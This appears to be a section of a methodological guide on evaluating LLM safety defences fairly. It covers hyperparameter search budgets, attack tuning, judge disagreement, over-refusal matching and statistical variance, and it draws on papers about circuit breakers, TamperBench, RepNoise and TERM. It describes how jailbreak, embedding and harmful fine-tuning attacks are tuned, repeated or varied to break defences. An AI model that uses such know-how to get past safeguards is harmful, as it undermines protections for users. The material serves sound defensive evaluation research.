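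Muhamed and colleagues put unusual effort into their baselines. They trained six earlier defences on six model families, with three configurations for each pair, or 108 runs. Their published comparison on Llama-3 uses released weights instead, but their comparison on the other five families includes retrained versions of four baselines: circuit breakers, RepBend, ReFAT (which trains the model with its refusal direction removed) and latent adversarial training, or LAT (which trains the model on deliberately disturbed activations).

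| | Trials per model | GPU time per trial | Total per model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circuit breakers | 3 | about 1 hour | 3 hours |
| RepBend | 3 | about 5 hours | 15 hours |
| ReFAT | 3 | about 8 hours | 24 hours |
| LAT | 3 | about 15 hours | 45 hours |
| Decoy directions | 30 | about 2 minutes | 1 hour |

The new defence had ten times as many trials as any baseline but used the least compute. If each baseline had been given the same compute as that search, circuit breakers would have had one run per model and LAT a fifteenth of a run. The last column excludes evaluation and some extra runs described below.

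The search for the new defence also covered more settings: the layers, the learning rate and four others. The baseline searches varied one or two settings, such as α for circuit breakers, and kept the layers and learning rate fixed. A single learning-rate range wouldn't have worked for every method, because RepBend used 0.00001 and circuit breakers 0.0001, while the best values for the decoys were between 0.002 and 0.021.

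When a baseline's best configuration still had an ASR above 50%, Muhamed and colleagues trained it for twice as many steps. They report that this usually made little difference. The results bear that out, but the exceptions are large. By this rule, nine of the 20 baseline-and-model pairs in the published comparison qualified for a longer run, and in three of them the longer run became the best configuration:

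- Circuit breakers on GLM-4 ended at 6.5%.
- RepBend on Gemma-2 ended at 5.5%.
- RepBend on Qwen3 ended at 24.8%.

Each of these must have been above 50% before the extra steps, so three configurations were too few to find how well some baselines could do. Circuit breakers on Mistral had an ASR of 35.2%, which was below the cut-off, so it never got a longer run. The new defence had an ASR of 0.0% on that model. Doubling the steps closed even bigger gaps elsewhere, so tuning could explain this one too.

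As a final check, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the original paper, the search ranges and the results so far, and asked it to propose one more configuration for each pair. None of its proposals beat the best earlier run. This is mild evidence that no obvious improvement was left, though one proposal per pair is much less than a full search.

Having the same AI agent tune every method, with the same instructions and number of runs, is an attractive way to equalise human effort. But the agent still needs equal information about each method. If it receives the new method's notes and failed experiments but only the published paper for the baseline, it has the same advantage in tuning the new method that the researchers have. It may also have learned about a well-known baseline from its training data, which would favour the baseline.

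### TamperBench and the settings of attacks

Attacks have hyperparameters too, and a badly tuned attack makes any defence look good. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built *TAMPERBENCH*, a benchmark for tampering, in which an attacker with a model's weights removes its safeguards, usually by fine-tuning it on harmful examples. They ran 40 trials for each pair of model and fine-tuning attack, varying the learning rate, the number of steps (from 16 to 1,024), the chat template and other settings.

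From the 40 trials, they kept the attack with the highest StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how fully and convincingly a model answers harmful requests. They considered only trials that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, by at most 10% of its original value. This limit matters because an attacker wants a model that is both compliant and capable. Without the limit, the highest-scoring full fine-tuning attack on Qwen3-8B cut the model's exam score from 59% to 18%.

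At least one attack scored above 0.74 on each of the 21 models, including five with defences. Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves, to three models, mostly with the default settings from the original papers. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, four of the seven changed the average score after malicious attacks by at most 0.04 compared with the undefended model.

This invites the objection that the defences were badly tuned, so Hossain and colleagues tuned two of them. Booster trains a model so that a step of harmful fine-tuning achieves less, and TAR-V is a version of TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training. The procedure had three stages:

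1. Weaken the attack to at most 64 steps with 2% harmful data, closer to what several of the defences were designed for, and find its best settings on the undefended model in 40 trials.
2. Run 30 trials of each defence against that fixed attack and keep the settings with the lowest score after the attack.
3. Search again for the best weak and strong attacks against the tuned defence.

The last stage prevents a defence from winning only because it suits one fixed attack. Against the weak attack, tuning lowered Booster's score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. It lowered TAR-V's score from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Tuning also reduced the damage to the exam score in five of six cases, although the search didn't select for that.

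Every version still scored at least 0.82 against the full-strength attack. The default settings had therefore hidden much of Booster's effectiveness against a weak attacker on one model, but the search didn't change the conclusion about strong attackers. That conclusion is less certain because the search optimised the defences against the weak attack only, and settings chosen against the strong attack might have done better.

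Booster had twelve settings in its search and TAR-V had nine, yet both got 30 trials. Some of those settings change the amount of training. Booster's search could choose between 2,500 and 10,000 alignment examples and one or two passes through them, so the amount of training could vary eightfold. This is fine for finding a defence's best performance, but part of Booster's gain may come from extra data or compute.

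A wider hyperparameter search doesn't always find a stronger attack. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Hossain and colleagues ran 70 trials of a fine-tuning attack with 64 harmful examples, and the best trials scored about 0.63. Searching over three optimisers instead of one produced no stronger attack, but increasing the data to 3,000 examples raised the best score to about 0.7.

### Keeping the original settings

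In many papers, researchers skip the search and run each baseline with its developers' settings. This is easy to describe and stops researchers from picking bad settings for a competing method. But on a new model or task, it amounts to a search with one trial.

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, took this approach to defences against harmful fine-tuning. They copied the baselines' settings from the original papers wherever those settings applied, and ran a hyperparameter search for their own method, which limits the share of safety examples on which the model gets much worse. In the main test, half of the fine-tuning examples were harmful. The table shows the share of 700 harmful prompts that Qwen-3.5-4B answered harmfully after being fine-tuned to classify film reviews.

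| Defence | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- |
| None | 54.6% |
| Vaccine | 68.8% |
| Booster | 66.5% |
| The new method | 34.0% |

Vaccine and Booster both did worse than no defence. Entesari and Fazlyab conclude that when much of the data is harmful, such methods move harm around instead of controlling it. Poorly chosen hyperparameters could also explain the result. In TamperBench, Booster showed a large improvement on another Qwen model, though the attack used only 2% harmful data.

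The models also received different amounts of safety training before the harmful fine-tuning. Vaccine and Booster had 20 epochs, as in their original papers, and the undefended model had 3. Giving an undefended model 20 epochs would show whether the extra epochs caused the damage. A small search over Booster's main weight would test the other explanation, that the weight was poorly chosen.

*NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) also kept the default settings for every baseline and attack, but its comparison is easier to trust. Its defence repeatedly finds the neurons most responsible for refusals and switches them off during training, so that other neurons learn to refuse too. The strongest attack tested, NeuroStrike, removes safety neurons from the finished model. On Llama-3.1-8B, it succeeded 4% of the time against NeuronGuard and 22% against SafeNeuron, the best baseline.

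Gao and colleagues then tried NeuronGuard with half and twice the weight on its safety loss, and no attack succeeded more than 8% of the time. NeuronGuard's lead over SafeNeuron therefore doesn't depend on finding exactly the right weight. They didn't run the same check on SafeNeuron, whose settings may have been far from the best ones for this model. Varying SafeNeuron's main setting in the same way would take only a few more runs.

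### When to retune an ablated arm

Ablations can create the same imbalance within a single method. The full version's hyperparameters are tuned, but a version with one part removed usually reuses those settings without its own search. Suppose the invented defence from earlier, tuned with nineteen trials to an ASR of 6%, has a part that does nothing useful. If the same settings are still the best after that part is removed, the ASR stays at 6%. But if the removal changes which settings work, the reused ones may be no better than a random pick, which would raise the ASR to 15% on average. The useless part would then appear to lower the ASR by 9 percentage points.

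Something similar seems to have happened in the decoy-direction study, where the decoy can replace a neuron's weights or be added to them. In the ablation on Llama-3, switching from replacing to adding raised the ASR from 1.8% to 16.5%, apparently with the other settings unchanged. In a separate comparison, each mode had its own 15-trial search, and the ASRs were 0% for replacing and 7% for adding. Replacing the weights thus appeared to lower the ASR by about 15 points without retuning and 7 with it, though the two comparisons may differ in other ways, since the ASR for replacing isn't the same in both.

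In an ablation of NeuronGuard, Gao and colleagues replaced its repeated search for safety neurons with SafeNeuron's one-time selection and changed nothing else. NeuroStrike's success rate rose from 4% to 29%, which is puzzling because the rate for SafeNeuron itself was only 22%. They attribute the increase to the selection becoming outdated as training changes the model, which is plausible. Another possible explanation is that the share of neurons to switch off was chosen for a selection that refreshes every 200 steps, and a different share might suit a fixed selection better. Retuning the share would help separate the two explanations.

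Whether to retune depends on the question:

- **What is lost if developers leave this part out?** Developers who build the simpler version would tune it, so the ablated arm needs its own search, with as many trials as the full method had.
- **Can this part be dropped from an existing recipe with no other changes?** The arm should keep the inherited settings, because retuning would answer a different question.
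- **Does the method work without tuning?** If this is the claim, neither arm should get a search on the new model. Both should use settings fixed in advance.

When an arm needs retuning, the search must not change the factors that the ablation holds fixed. A search for the best learning rate with a new loss shouldn't also choose the number of steps, or the measured effect of the loss will include the effect of any extra compute. Likewise, if an ablation compares probe features, the search can retune the probe's regularisation but must keep the layers that the ablation specifies.

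Retuning everything can take too much compute. In the running example, 20 trials for each of the eight arms would take 160 training runs, or about 133 GPU-hours if baseline-length runs take 20 minutes each and longer runs take 80 minutes. Retuning only the learning rate and the main loss weight, with five trials per arm, would take 40 runs and about 33 GPU-hours, not counting evaluation. If the arms rank in the same order with inherited and retuned settings, a larger search is less urgent.

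### Choosing the winner of a search

A search also needs a rule for picking the winner, and the data for that choice must be separate from the data for the final result. Suppose 20 configurations all have a true ASR of 15%, and a researcher tests each on 100 harmful requests. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will show an ASR of about 9% on average, purely by chance. Testing the chosen configuration on new requests would give 15% on average. Reporting the 9% would favor the method with more trials, even if its settings had no effect.

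Testing on new requests removes this bias, but it doesn't show whether the defence works against other kinds of attack. A defence tuned and tested on GCG may work only against GCG, even if the test requests are new. Researchers can check this by keeping at least one kind of attack out of the search and testing on it.

The rule also has to limit how much usefulness a defence may lose. In the decoy-direction study, the new defence's configuration had to keep the drop in answers to harmless prompts below 20 percentage points where possible. For the baselines, the researchers picked the configuration with the lowest ASR and set no such limit. LAT's chosen version on Qwen3, the third of three configurations and apparently the one with the strongest disturbance, had an ASR of 0%, but it fully answered none of the harmless requests in XSTest and scored 2.35 out of 10 for conversation. A milder version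 might have stopped most attacks and remained usable, but this rule would have rejected it if its ASR was at all above 0%.

Muhamed and colleagues report these scores and limit some of their claims to defences that preserve usefulness. Readers therefore know about the broken models, but they can't tell how a usable version of LAT would have compared.

The rule suggested earlier for choosing checkpoints also works for a whole search. The researcher discards every trial above a fixed over-refusal rate, such as 5%, and keeps the remaining trial with the lowest ASR on the validation attacks. A second limit should protect the quality of ordinary answers, for instance by requiring an MT-Bench score no more than 0.2 below the undefended model's. The researcher has to set the limits for every arm before the first trial, and shouldn't return to the search after seeing the test result.

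Choosing among checkpoints is part of the search. Saving ten checkpoints from each of 20 trials gives the researcher 200 models to choose from, although checkpoints from the same run tend to score alike. Every method should therefore save the same number of checkpoints.

The exact limits matter less than setting them early and applying them to both methods. If the ranking differs between a 5% and a 10% over-refusal limit, the paper should report both rankings. If no trial in an arm meets the limits, that arm's row in the results should give the number of trials and the closest miss. Selecting the trial with the lowest ASR instead would readmit the broken models that the limits were meant to exclude.

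## Attacking and judging every arm in the same way

After the search, the researcher attacks the chosen version of each arm and counts the successes. This measurement can favour one arm even if the search was fair, because an attack may work better against one defence than another, and a judge may misclassify the kind of reply that one defence tends to produce. An arm can also get a low attack success rate (ASR) just by refusing more requests of every kind.

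### Identical attacks and equally strong attacks

The simplest test sends the same attack prompts to every arm. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *TERM*, which tests a defence of the same name that needs no training. The defence measures how widely the model spreads its attention as it writes. When the spread stays unusually high for that prompt, it weakens or reverses what one layer adds to the activations. For each model, every defence faced the same prompts, so the differences between defences couldn't be due to some getting easier prompts.

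Identical prompts can still be a much weaker attack on one defence than on another. For example, Chu and colleagues' scaled Mistral resisted fixed prompts much better than prompts regenerated against it. This problem favours a new defence over a published baseline, because other researchers have had time to look for the baseline's weaknesses and nobody has yet tried to break the new defence.

A defence's training can have the same effect. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, give the example of R2D2, the adversarially trained model that circuit breakers outperformed. Its developers trained it against GCG, which tries to make the model open its answer with a set phrase. R2D2 holds up fairly well against other attacks with that aim, but not against PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. A test using only attacks like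 GCG would overstate R2D2's robustness.

Attacks are equally strong when each arm's attacker has the same knowledge and budget and is free to adapt to that arm. If the attacker can see the baseline's weights, the attacker facing the new defence should see that defence's weights too, along with any probe and its threshold. In the running example, the researcher would run the same attack procedure from scratch against each of the eight arms. Dang and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work, so their results apply to attackers who don't know that TERM is in use.

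Attack budgets need as much care as training budgets. Most papers report an attack at a single budget, usually the one that gave the highest ASR the researchers could reach with their resources. Beyer and colleagues recommend fixing either the budget or the success rate when comparing attacks, and the same applies when comparing arms. Plotting ASR against attack budget is better still, because a defence that only slows the attacker down looks strong at a small budget and ineffective at a large one.

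The gap between two attacks' compute budgets also depends on the unit. With default settings, GCG takes 256,000 forward passes per request and PAIR takes up to about 60,000, a ratio of about four. The gap is larger in tokens, because each GCG pass processes a whole prompt, while each PAIR pass in this count generates one token. If the prompts are 100 tokens long, GCG processes about 25 million tokens, while PAIR processes up to about 60,000 plus the tokens in its prompts.

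### Six settings of one attack

Simko and colleagues show how much an attack's success rate (ASR) can depend on its settings. They ran their embedding attack on Llama-3-8B in six versions, which differed in step size, starting text and stopping rule. The table gives the ASR on 41 harmful requests, scored by StrongREJECT. In the last row, a request counts as broken if any of the six versions broke it.

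| Setting | No defence | Circuit breakers | RepBend | Triplet loss with simulated attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 56% | 12% | 2% | 5% |
| 2 | 27% | 12% | 10% | 0% |
| 3 | 68% | 2% | 20% | 0% |
| 4 | 71% | 2% | 12% | 0% |
| 5 | 24% | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| 6 | 73% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Any of the six | 90% | 29% | 39% | 5% |

Circuit breakers and RepBend each win under three settings. A paper that attacked both defences identically, but only under setting 1, would report that RepBend is far safer, with one request broken against five for circuit breakers. Using only setting 3 would reverse the result, with eight requests broken for RepBend and one for circuit breakers.

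Tuning the attack on the undefended model would have misled a researcher into concluding that both defences work almost perfectly. Setting 6 is the strongest attack on that model, at 73%, but it succeeded on none of the requests against circuit breakers and one against RepBend.

The last row is the fairest comparison in the table, because every defence faces the same six attempts and the attacker keeps whichever works. The settings also expose different weaknesses, since no single setting succeeded on more than five requests against circuit breakers, but together they succeeded on twelve. A seventh setting might succeed on more, and it might not affect all the arms equally.

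### Repeating the attack

An attack can succeed in one run and fail in the next, even with the same settings. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) re-tested two defences against harmful fine-tuning, TAR and RepNoise. RepNoise trains a model to turn its activations on harmful text into random noise. Its developers had reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

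Qi and colleagues used the released RepNoise weights and the original code, data, settings and harmfulness classifier. Their only change was to shuffle the fine-tuning data, using a different random order for each of five runs. At two of the learning rates from the original paper, the worst run left the defended model almost as harmful as ordinary Llama-2-7B-Chat. With shuffling turned off, they reproduced the published result. TAR, whose developers had claimed resistance to thousands of steps of fine-tuning, also failed under some seeds when Qi and colleagues repeated attacks from the TAR paper.

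Other small changes also weakened the defences, including a different implementation of the same fine-tuning, slightly different fine-tuning settings and a new prompt template at test time. Qi and colleagues used only the kinds of attack that the two original papers claimed to defend against.

An attacker who has the weights can repeat an attack and keep the best result. If a single run succeeds 20% of the time, at least one of five independent runs succeeds 67% of the time. Every arm therefore needs the same number of runs and the same reported statistic. Comparing the most successful of five attacks on the baseline with a single attack on the new defence would make the new defence look better even if the two were equally robust.

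Qi and colleagues point to burglary ratings for safes as a model for stating the limits of a defence. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A defence could come with a similar statement of the attacker's access, number of runs and compute in its tests. Two arms are comparable only if these limits are the same for both.

### Two judges, two rankings

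The table of six settings used only StrongREJECT. Simko and colleagues also scored the attacks with HarmBench, which gave much higher rates in their ablation. Over all six settings, circuit breakers failed on 37 of the 41 requests (90.24%) when judged by HarmBench, but only 12 (29.27%) when judged by StrongREJECT. RepBend failed on 30 by HarmBench and 16 by StrongREJECT.

Circuit breakers barely work when HarmBench is the judge, and RepBend does better. With StrongREJECT, circuit breakers stop most of the attacks and RepBend does worse. The choice of judge also changes the result for the new method, a triplet loss, on Mistral-7B. By StrongREJECT's count, the triplet loss let through 14 requests and circuit breakers let through 17, but by HarmBench's count the numbers were 40 and 35. Simko and colleagues say that their method outperforms circuit breakers on Mistral, which is true only under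 StrongREJECT.

They explain that HarmBench tends to classify a reply by its first few words, even if the rest is nonsense. They consider StrongREJECT's graded score more accurate for such replies, and count any score above 0.5 as a successful attack. A circuit-breaker model under attack often starts to comply and then produces gibberish, so the choice of grader affects its results more than those of a defence that refuses from the first word.

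StrongREJECT can still be wrong, since a reply can reveal something dangerous before it becomes incoherent. It rejected at least 25 of the attacks on the circuit-breaker model that HarmBench counted as successes. Reading those replies would show whether 29% or 90% is closer to the truth.

Such disagreements are common. Beyer and colleagues compared the same two judges on more than five million replies and found gaps of up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% between models, even among four models derived from the same Mistral 7B. They also cite an earlier finding that judges wrongly flag circuit-breaker replies more often than those of other models. They recommend using more than one judge and checking about 100 replies by hand for each new attack or defence. In an ablation, this sample should include replies from every arm, in random order and without labels, because an arm with a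 new loss may produce a kind of failure that is new to every judge.

Judge errors also add up over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and the attacker gets 60 tries at each request, the chance of at least one false alarm per request is 45% when the errors are independent. If one arm garbles its replies and the judge wrongly flags them more often, extra attempts would inflate that arm's measured attack success rate more. Reading the apparent successes removes most of this bias.

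### Matching the over-refusal rate

Even with a fair attack and a good judge, a comparison can mislead if the arms refuse different amounts. Suppose that a monitor adds the scores of two probes and blocks any request above 10. It blocks 2% of harmless requests and has an ASR of 6% (all the figures in this example are invented). Removing the second probe roughly halves the scores. If the threshold stays at 10, the monitor blocks almost nothing and the ASR rises to 30%, so the second probe seems to lower the ASR by 24 points. Lowering the threshold to 5.5 makes the monitor block 2% of harmless requests again, with an ASR of 8%. At that matched rate, the second probe lowers the ASR by only 2 points, and the other 22 came from not adjusting the threshold to the lower scores.

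To avoid this, the researcher can match the arms before attacking them:

1. Set aside some harmless requests for calibration and keep them out of the final test.
2. Adjust each arm's threshold or strength until it blocks the same share of them, for instance 2%.
3. Freeze every arm, then run the attacks.
4. Measure over-refusal again on new harmless requests and report it, because the match will only be approximate.

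The calibration set has to be large enough for the target rate. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts, so each prompt changes the measured rate by 0.4 percentage points, which is too coarse to match two arms at 0.1%. The kind of request matters too, because two arms matched on one set could have very different refusal rates on another. On Qwen2.5, a steering defence called AdaSteer refused 4.8% of XSTest but 13.0% of OKTest, another set of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

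Subtracting the over-refusal rate from the share of attacks blocked is no substitute for matching. Dang and colleagues score each defence this way. On Qwen3-14B, TERM raised the share of attacks blocked from 72.7% to 79.1% and over-refusal from 2.9% to 7.4%, so the score rose by about 2 points. But the score gives a refused harmless request the same weight as a successful attack, and a company whose users are nearly all harmless might well prefer the undefended model.

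### What TERM's ablation measured

Dang and colleagues also removed four parts of TERM one at a time on Llama-3.1-8B. To compute the signal that controls the intervention, TERM subtracts the prompt's own baseline from the current spread of attention, divides the result by its typical recent size, compares it with a threshold, and then accumulates it over successive tokens. A strong enough signal reverses the layer's contribution instead of just shrinking it.

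| Version | Attacks blocked | Over-refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full TERM | 97.00% | 1.43% |
| No accumulation over tokens | 94.00% | 83.40% |
| No prompt baseline | 93.71% | 77.83% |
| No scaling by typical size | 40.86% | 4.63% |
| No reversal | 41.71% | 3.30% |

The over-refusal column shows that the version without accumulation refuses most harmless requests, so it blocks attacks largely by refusing requests of any kind. If the paper had reported only blocked attacks, accumulation would have appeared to add just 3 points and seemed dispensable.

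Dang and colleagues say they ran the ablation "under otherwise identical experimental settings" and mention no recalibration. The table therefore shows that TERM's settings stop working when a part is missing, but not how well the simpler versions would do with their own settings.

Judging by TERM's formulas, recalibration could matter a lot. Attention spread runs from 0 to 1, and TERM applies its threshold of 0.3 to the scaled signal. If removing the scaling means using the raw signal, a lasting rise of 0.05 no longer comes near the threshold. With the paper's settings, the layer's contribution then shrinks by only about 6%, whereas the full version would reverse it completely. If the prompt baseline is set to zero instead, nearly every prompt seems to have an unusually wide spread, and the intervention runs at full strength even on harmless requests. Moving the threshold would help when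 the scaling is removed, and a larger safety margin might help when the baseline is zero.

The result for accumulation is harder to explain. TERM has a setting, ρ, that controls how much of the old signal carries over to the next token and is normally 0.5. At ρ = 0.3, over-refusal on XSTest was 2.4%. If the ablation simply set ρ to 0, over-refusal on XSTest must have been at least 66.8%, because the ablation's 83.40% is an average over XSTest and OKTest, and OKTest can't exceed 100%. Perhaps over-refusal rises sharply somewhere between ρ = 0.3 and 0, or perhaps the ablated version differed in some other way.

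The missing arm has no accumulation, and its threshold and strength are reset until it refuses about 1.4% of harmless requests. If it still blocked over 90% of attacks, accumulation would be unnecessary. If it blocked only around 40%, the claim that accumulation matters would have much better support. TERM needs no training, so this would take only evaluation time.

### Noise from the evaluation code

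Results tables leave out many choices made in the evaluation code. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against undefended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in several ways that a careful researcher might choose.

| Set-up | ASR |
| --- | --- |
| Meta's chat template, strict filter on allowed characters, 16-bit weights | 77% |
| Hugging Face's chat template instead | 85% |
| The filter from a widely used GCG program instead | 78% |
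| A filter that also allows non-ASCII characters | 73% |
| Weights rounded to 8 bits | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

Excluding the last row, the results range from 71% to 85% for the same attack on the same undefended model. That 14-point spread is as large as the whole improvement in the running example. A researcher who rounds the baseline's weights to 8 bits to save memory, but runs the new defence in 16 bits, could give the baseline an advantage of about 6 points without changing either method. In another test, on Llama-2-7B, mishandling an invisible space character cut the attack's success rate by 28%.

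Beyer and colleagues also discuss the opposing view, that machine learning has made plenty of progress with flawed metrics. This is a fair point when an error affects every arm equally, since the ranking can still be correct. It's less reassuring in an ablation, where an arm trained with one chat template may perform worse relative to the others when the evaluation uses a different template. Running the main comparison under two reasonable set-ups would reveal this uneven effect.

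The undefended model's scores can also reveal inconsistencies within a single paper. One of the seven attacks in the TERM paper, Cipher, hides the request in a code. In the main table, undefended Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 each block 0% of Cipher attacks. Yet the two weakest ablated versions of TERM on Llama-3.1 each blocked 99%, and nine other undefended models blocked between 91% and 99%. Dang and colleagues say they used the same prompts and judging throughout each comparison, so the models may really differ that much. It's also possible that replies to coded requests are often gibberish, and that gibberish was counted as a blocked attack in some rows but not in others.

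The question matters because TERM's lead on Gemma-2, one of the main results, depends on Cipher. TERM blocked 89.3% of attacks on average, and AdaSteer, the strongest baseline, blocked 85.9%. Without Cipher, the averages are 87.5% and 87.7%. Adding a row for undefended Llama-3.1 to the ablation table, produced by the same code as the other rows, would show whether the 0% and the 99% come from the same measurement.

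## Telling a real difference from chance

If a researcher trains the same defence twice and attacks both copies in the same way, the two attack success rates (ASRs) will usually differ. A gap between two arms is informative only if it's larger than the gaps that appear when nothing has changed. Four things can vary when somebody repeats a comparison:

- the test prompts, since 80 harmful requests are a small sample of those an attacker could make;
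- the sampled responses, since a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time;
- the attack, which often makes random choices as it searches;
- the training run, in which the seed sets the starting values of the adapters and the order of the examples.

To measure the effect of one source of randomness, the researcher repeats that step and keeps the rest fixed. None of these sources is negligible. *The Instability of Safety*, a 2025 paper on repeated sampling, found that judging a prompt by a single response misclassified 7.6% of prompts. In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025), one measure of an attack's success on the same Llama model was 42%, 56% or 65%, depending on the attack's seed.

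The choice of training seed can also affect safety results. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two models on two harmless datasets, using five seeds for each combination. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another, though some of that gap may come from sampling the responses. Every fine-tuned model was still clearly less safe than the model it started from, so the finding that fine-tuning lowers safety didn't depend on the seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reran one training recipe with new seeds and estimated that the variance from training was roughly twice the sampling variance that papers usually report.

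### What more prompts can't fix

Suppose a researcher trains r copies of an arm and tests each on the same n prompts, with K responses per prompt. Leaving out the attack's own randomness, the variance of the arm's average ASR is roughly

σ_T²/r + σ_P²/n + σ_R²/(r·n·K).

σ_T is the standard deviation between training runs, σ_P is the standard deviation between prompts, and σ_R describes how much single responses to the same prompt vary. Take σ_T = 2 points and σ_P = 30 points, with enough responses to ignore the last term. One training run and 200 prompts give a standard error of 2.9 points. Using 2,000 prompts lowers it to 2.1, and no number of prompts can bring it below 2. Five training runs with 2,000 prompts bring it down to 1.1.

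Most published confidence intervals account only for variation across prompts, so they apply only to the two trained models being compared. That's enough for choosing between two released models. A claim that one loss function is better than another is about what training with each loss tends to produce, so it needs several training runs with each.

Krishnamachari calls the usual mistake pseudoreplication: counting repeated observations of one unit as if they were independent. A thousand responses from one trained model still come from only one training run. His default remedy is to reduce each run to a single number, such as its attack success rate (ASR), and compute the interval from those numbers.

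### Eighty attacks on two defences

The triplet-loss study includes a small test that shows how much can be concluded from counts alone. Simko and colleagues ran REINFORCE-GCG once on each of 80 harmful requests and used two judges, StrongREJECT and HarmBench, to count successes. Neither judge counted any against the full triplet loss without simulated attacks (arm A3). Against the released circuit breakers, StrongREJECT counted 3 and HarmBench counted 11, though HarmBench tends to count garbled replies as successes.

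| Judge | Circuit breakers | Triplet loss | Fisher's test | McNemar's test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StrongREJECT | 3 of 80 | 0 of 80 | p = 0.25 | p = 0.25 |
| HarmBench | 11 of 80 | 0 of 80 | p = 0.0007 | p = 0.001 |

The p-values are calculated from the published counts. A p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the two defences are equally good. If they are, the 3 successes in StrongREJECT are equally likely to fall on any of the 160 attacks. The chance that all three fall among the 80 attacks on circuit breakers is (80 × 79 × 78)/(160 × 159 × 158), or 12.3%, and including the equally extreme result in the other direction gives 25%. Chance could therefore easily explain the difference in StrongREJECT, but it could hardly explain the one in HarmBench.

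An ASR of 0% also has a margin of error. If the true rate is q, the chance that 80 attacks in a row fail is (1 − q)⁸⁰, which equals 2.5% when q is about 4.5%, so 4.5% is the upper limit of the exact 95% interval for 0 of 80. For 3 of 80, the interval runs from 0.8% to 10.6%, so StrongREJECT's counts don't show that the two defences are equal either.

The test was too small for us to learn much about a strong baseline. Even when the new defence stops every attack, the baseline has to fail on at least 6 of 80 requests before Fisher's test gives a p-value below 0.05. Arm A4 appeared to do worse than A3, with 3 failures to 0 by HarmBench's count, but the p-value for that difference is 0.25.

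Both defences were tested on the same 80 requests, so a paired test such as McNemar's is the better choice. It ignores requests on which both defences had the same result and tests whether the rest split evenly between them. This usually requires the result for every request, but the totals are enough here because the triplet loss never failed, so the results differ only where circuit breakers failed. With 3 such failures, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25, and with 11 it is 2 × (1/2)¹¹ ≈ 0.001.

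Pairing results by request often makes a useful difference, but not always. Suppose one arm fails on 20 of 80 requests and another fails on 12 of the same 80. Fisher's test, which ignores pairing, gives a p-value of about 0.17. If the second arm's 12 failures are all among the first arm's 20, the arms differ on 8 requests, all in the same direction, and McNemar's test gives 0.008. If they share only 6 failures, the arms differ on 20 requests, split 14 to 6, and McNemar's test gives 0.12. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a paper publishes only totals.

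None of these tests measures how much the results would vary if the models were retrained. The circuit-breaker arm is a single released model, and the table has one result for the triplet loss. HarmBench's counts are therefore strong evidence that these two models differ on this attack, but weaker evidence about how the two losses compare.

### 150 models with the same safety training

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how much models vary when only the training seed differs. They started from 75 base models with 1 billion parameters, covering 25 pretraining data recipes with three seeds each. They gave every base model the same safety training twice, shuffling the examples differently each time. Each of the resulting 150 models answered each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

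The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in how often a model broke, the pretraining run for 32%, and the order of the safety-training examples for 19%. Estimating a recipe's average from a single model gave a standard error of 3.44 points, and using three base models cut this to 1.99. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, they got the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged against the average of all six models per recipe.

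The models also differed in which prompts made them fail. When two models shared a base model, their failure rates across prompts had a correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 when the pretraining seed differed, and only to 0.779 when the recipe differed too. Of 91 attack templates, the same one was most effective against both models in 67% of pairs with the same base model, but in only 27% of pairs with different pretraining seeds.

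Most ablations of a defence start every arm from the same base model, so the pretraining seed doesn't affect the comparison, but the safety-training seed still does. If the split of the variance also applies to the 3.44 points, the safety-training seed alone moves a single model's result by about 2 points and the difference between two single models by about 3. In the running example, the new loss lowers the baseline's ASR by 2 points. A comparison with one run per arm could easily miss an effect of that size or show it reversed.

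These figures are only a rough guide for other defences. The models are small, and the judge missed so many refusals that it estimated the average failure rate at 53%, while an audit suggested 28%. Attack success rates may also vary less between seeds when they are close to zero.

Sharing a base model also has a drawback, because the result may not carry over to another one. A defence that beats the baseline on one Llama model has done so for only one pretraining run. Testing a second base model can show whether the advantage holds beyond that run, which ten more seeds on the first model cannot.

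### Eight responses per prompt and one training run per arm

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, show how to do a careful paired analysis and what its limits are. They tried to make VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, refuse more harmful requests. One arm used evolution strategies (ES), which try random changes to the weights and move towards those that score well. A second arm, ESPG, added to ES a pull back towards the original weights. A third used GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, with a larger training set.

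They tested each model on 200 harmful prompts with eight responses per prompt. The original model's responses were unsafe 15.4% of the time.

| Arm | Change in unsafe responses, in points | 95% interval | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ES | −1.69 | −3.9 to +0.4 | 0.124 |
| ESPG | −5.50 | −7.6 to −3.5 | below 0.001 |
| GRPO | −0.19 | −1.9 to +1.6 | 0.857 |

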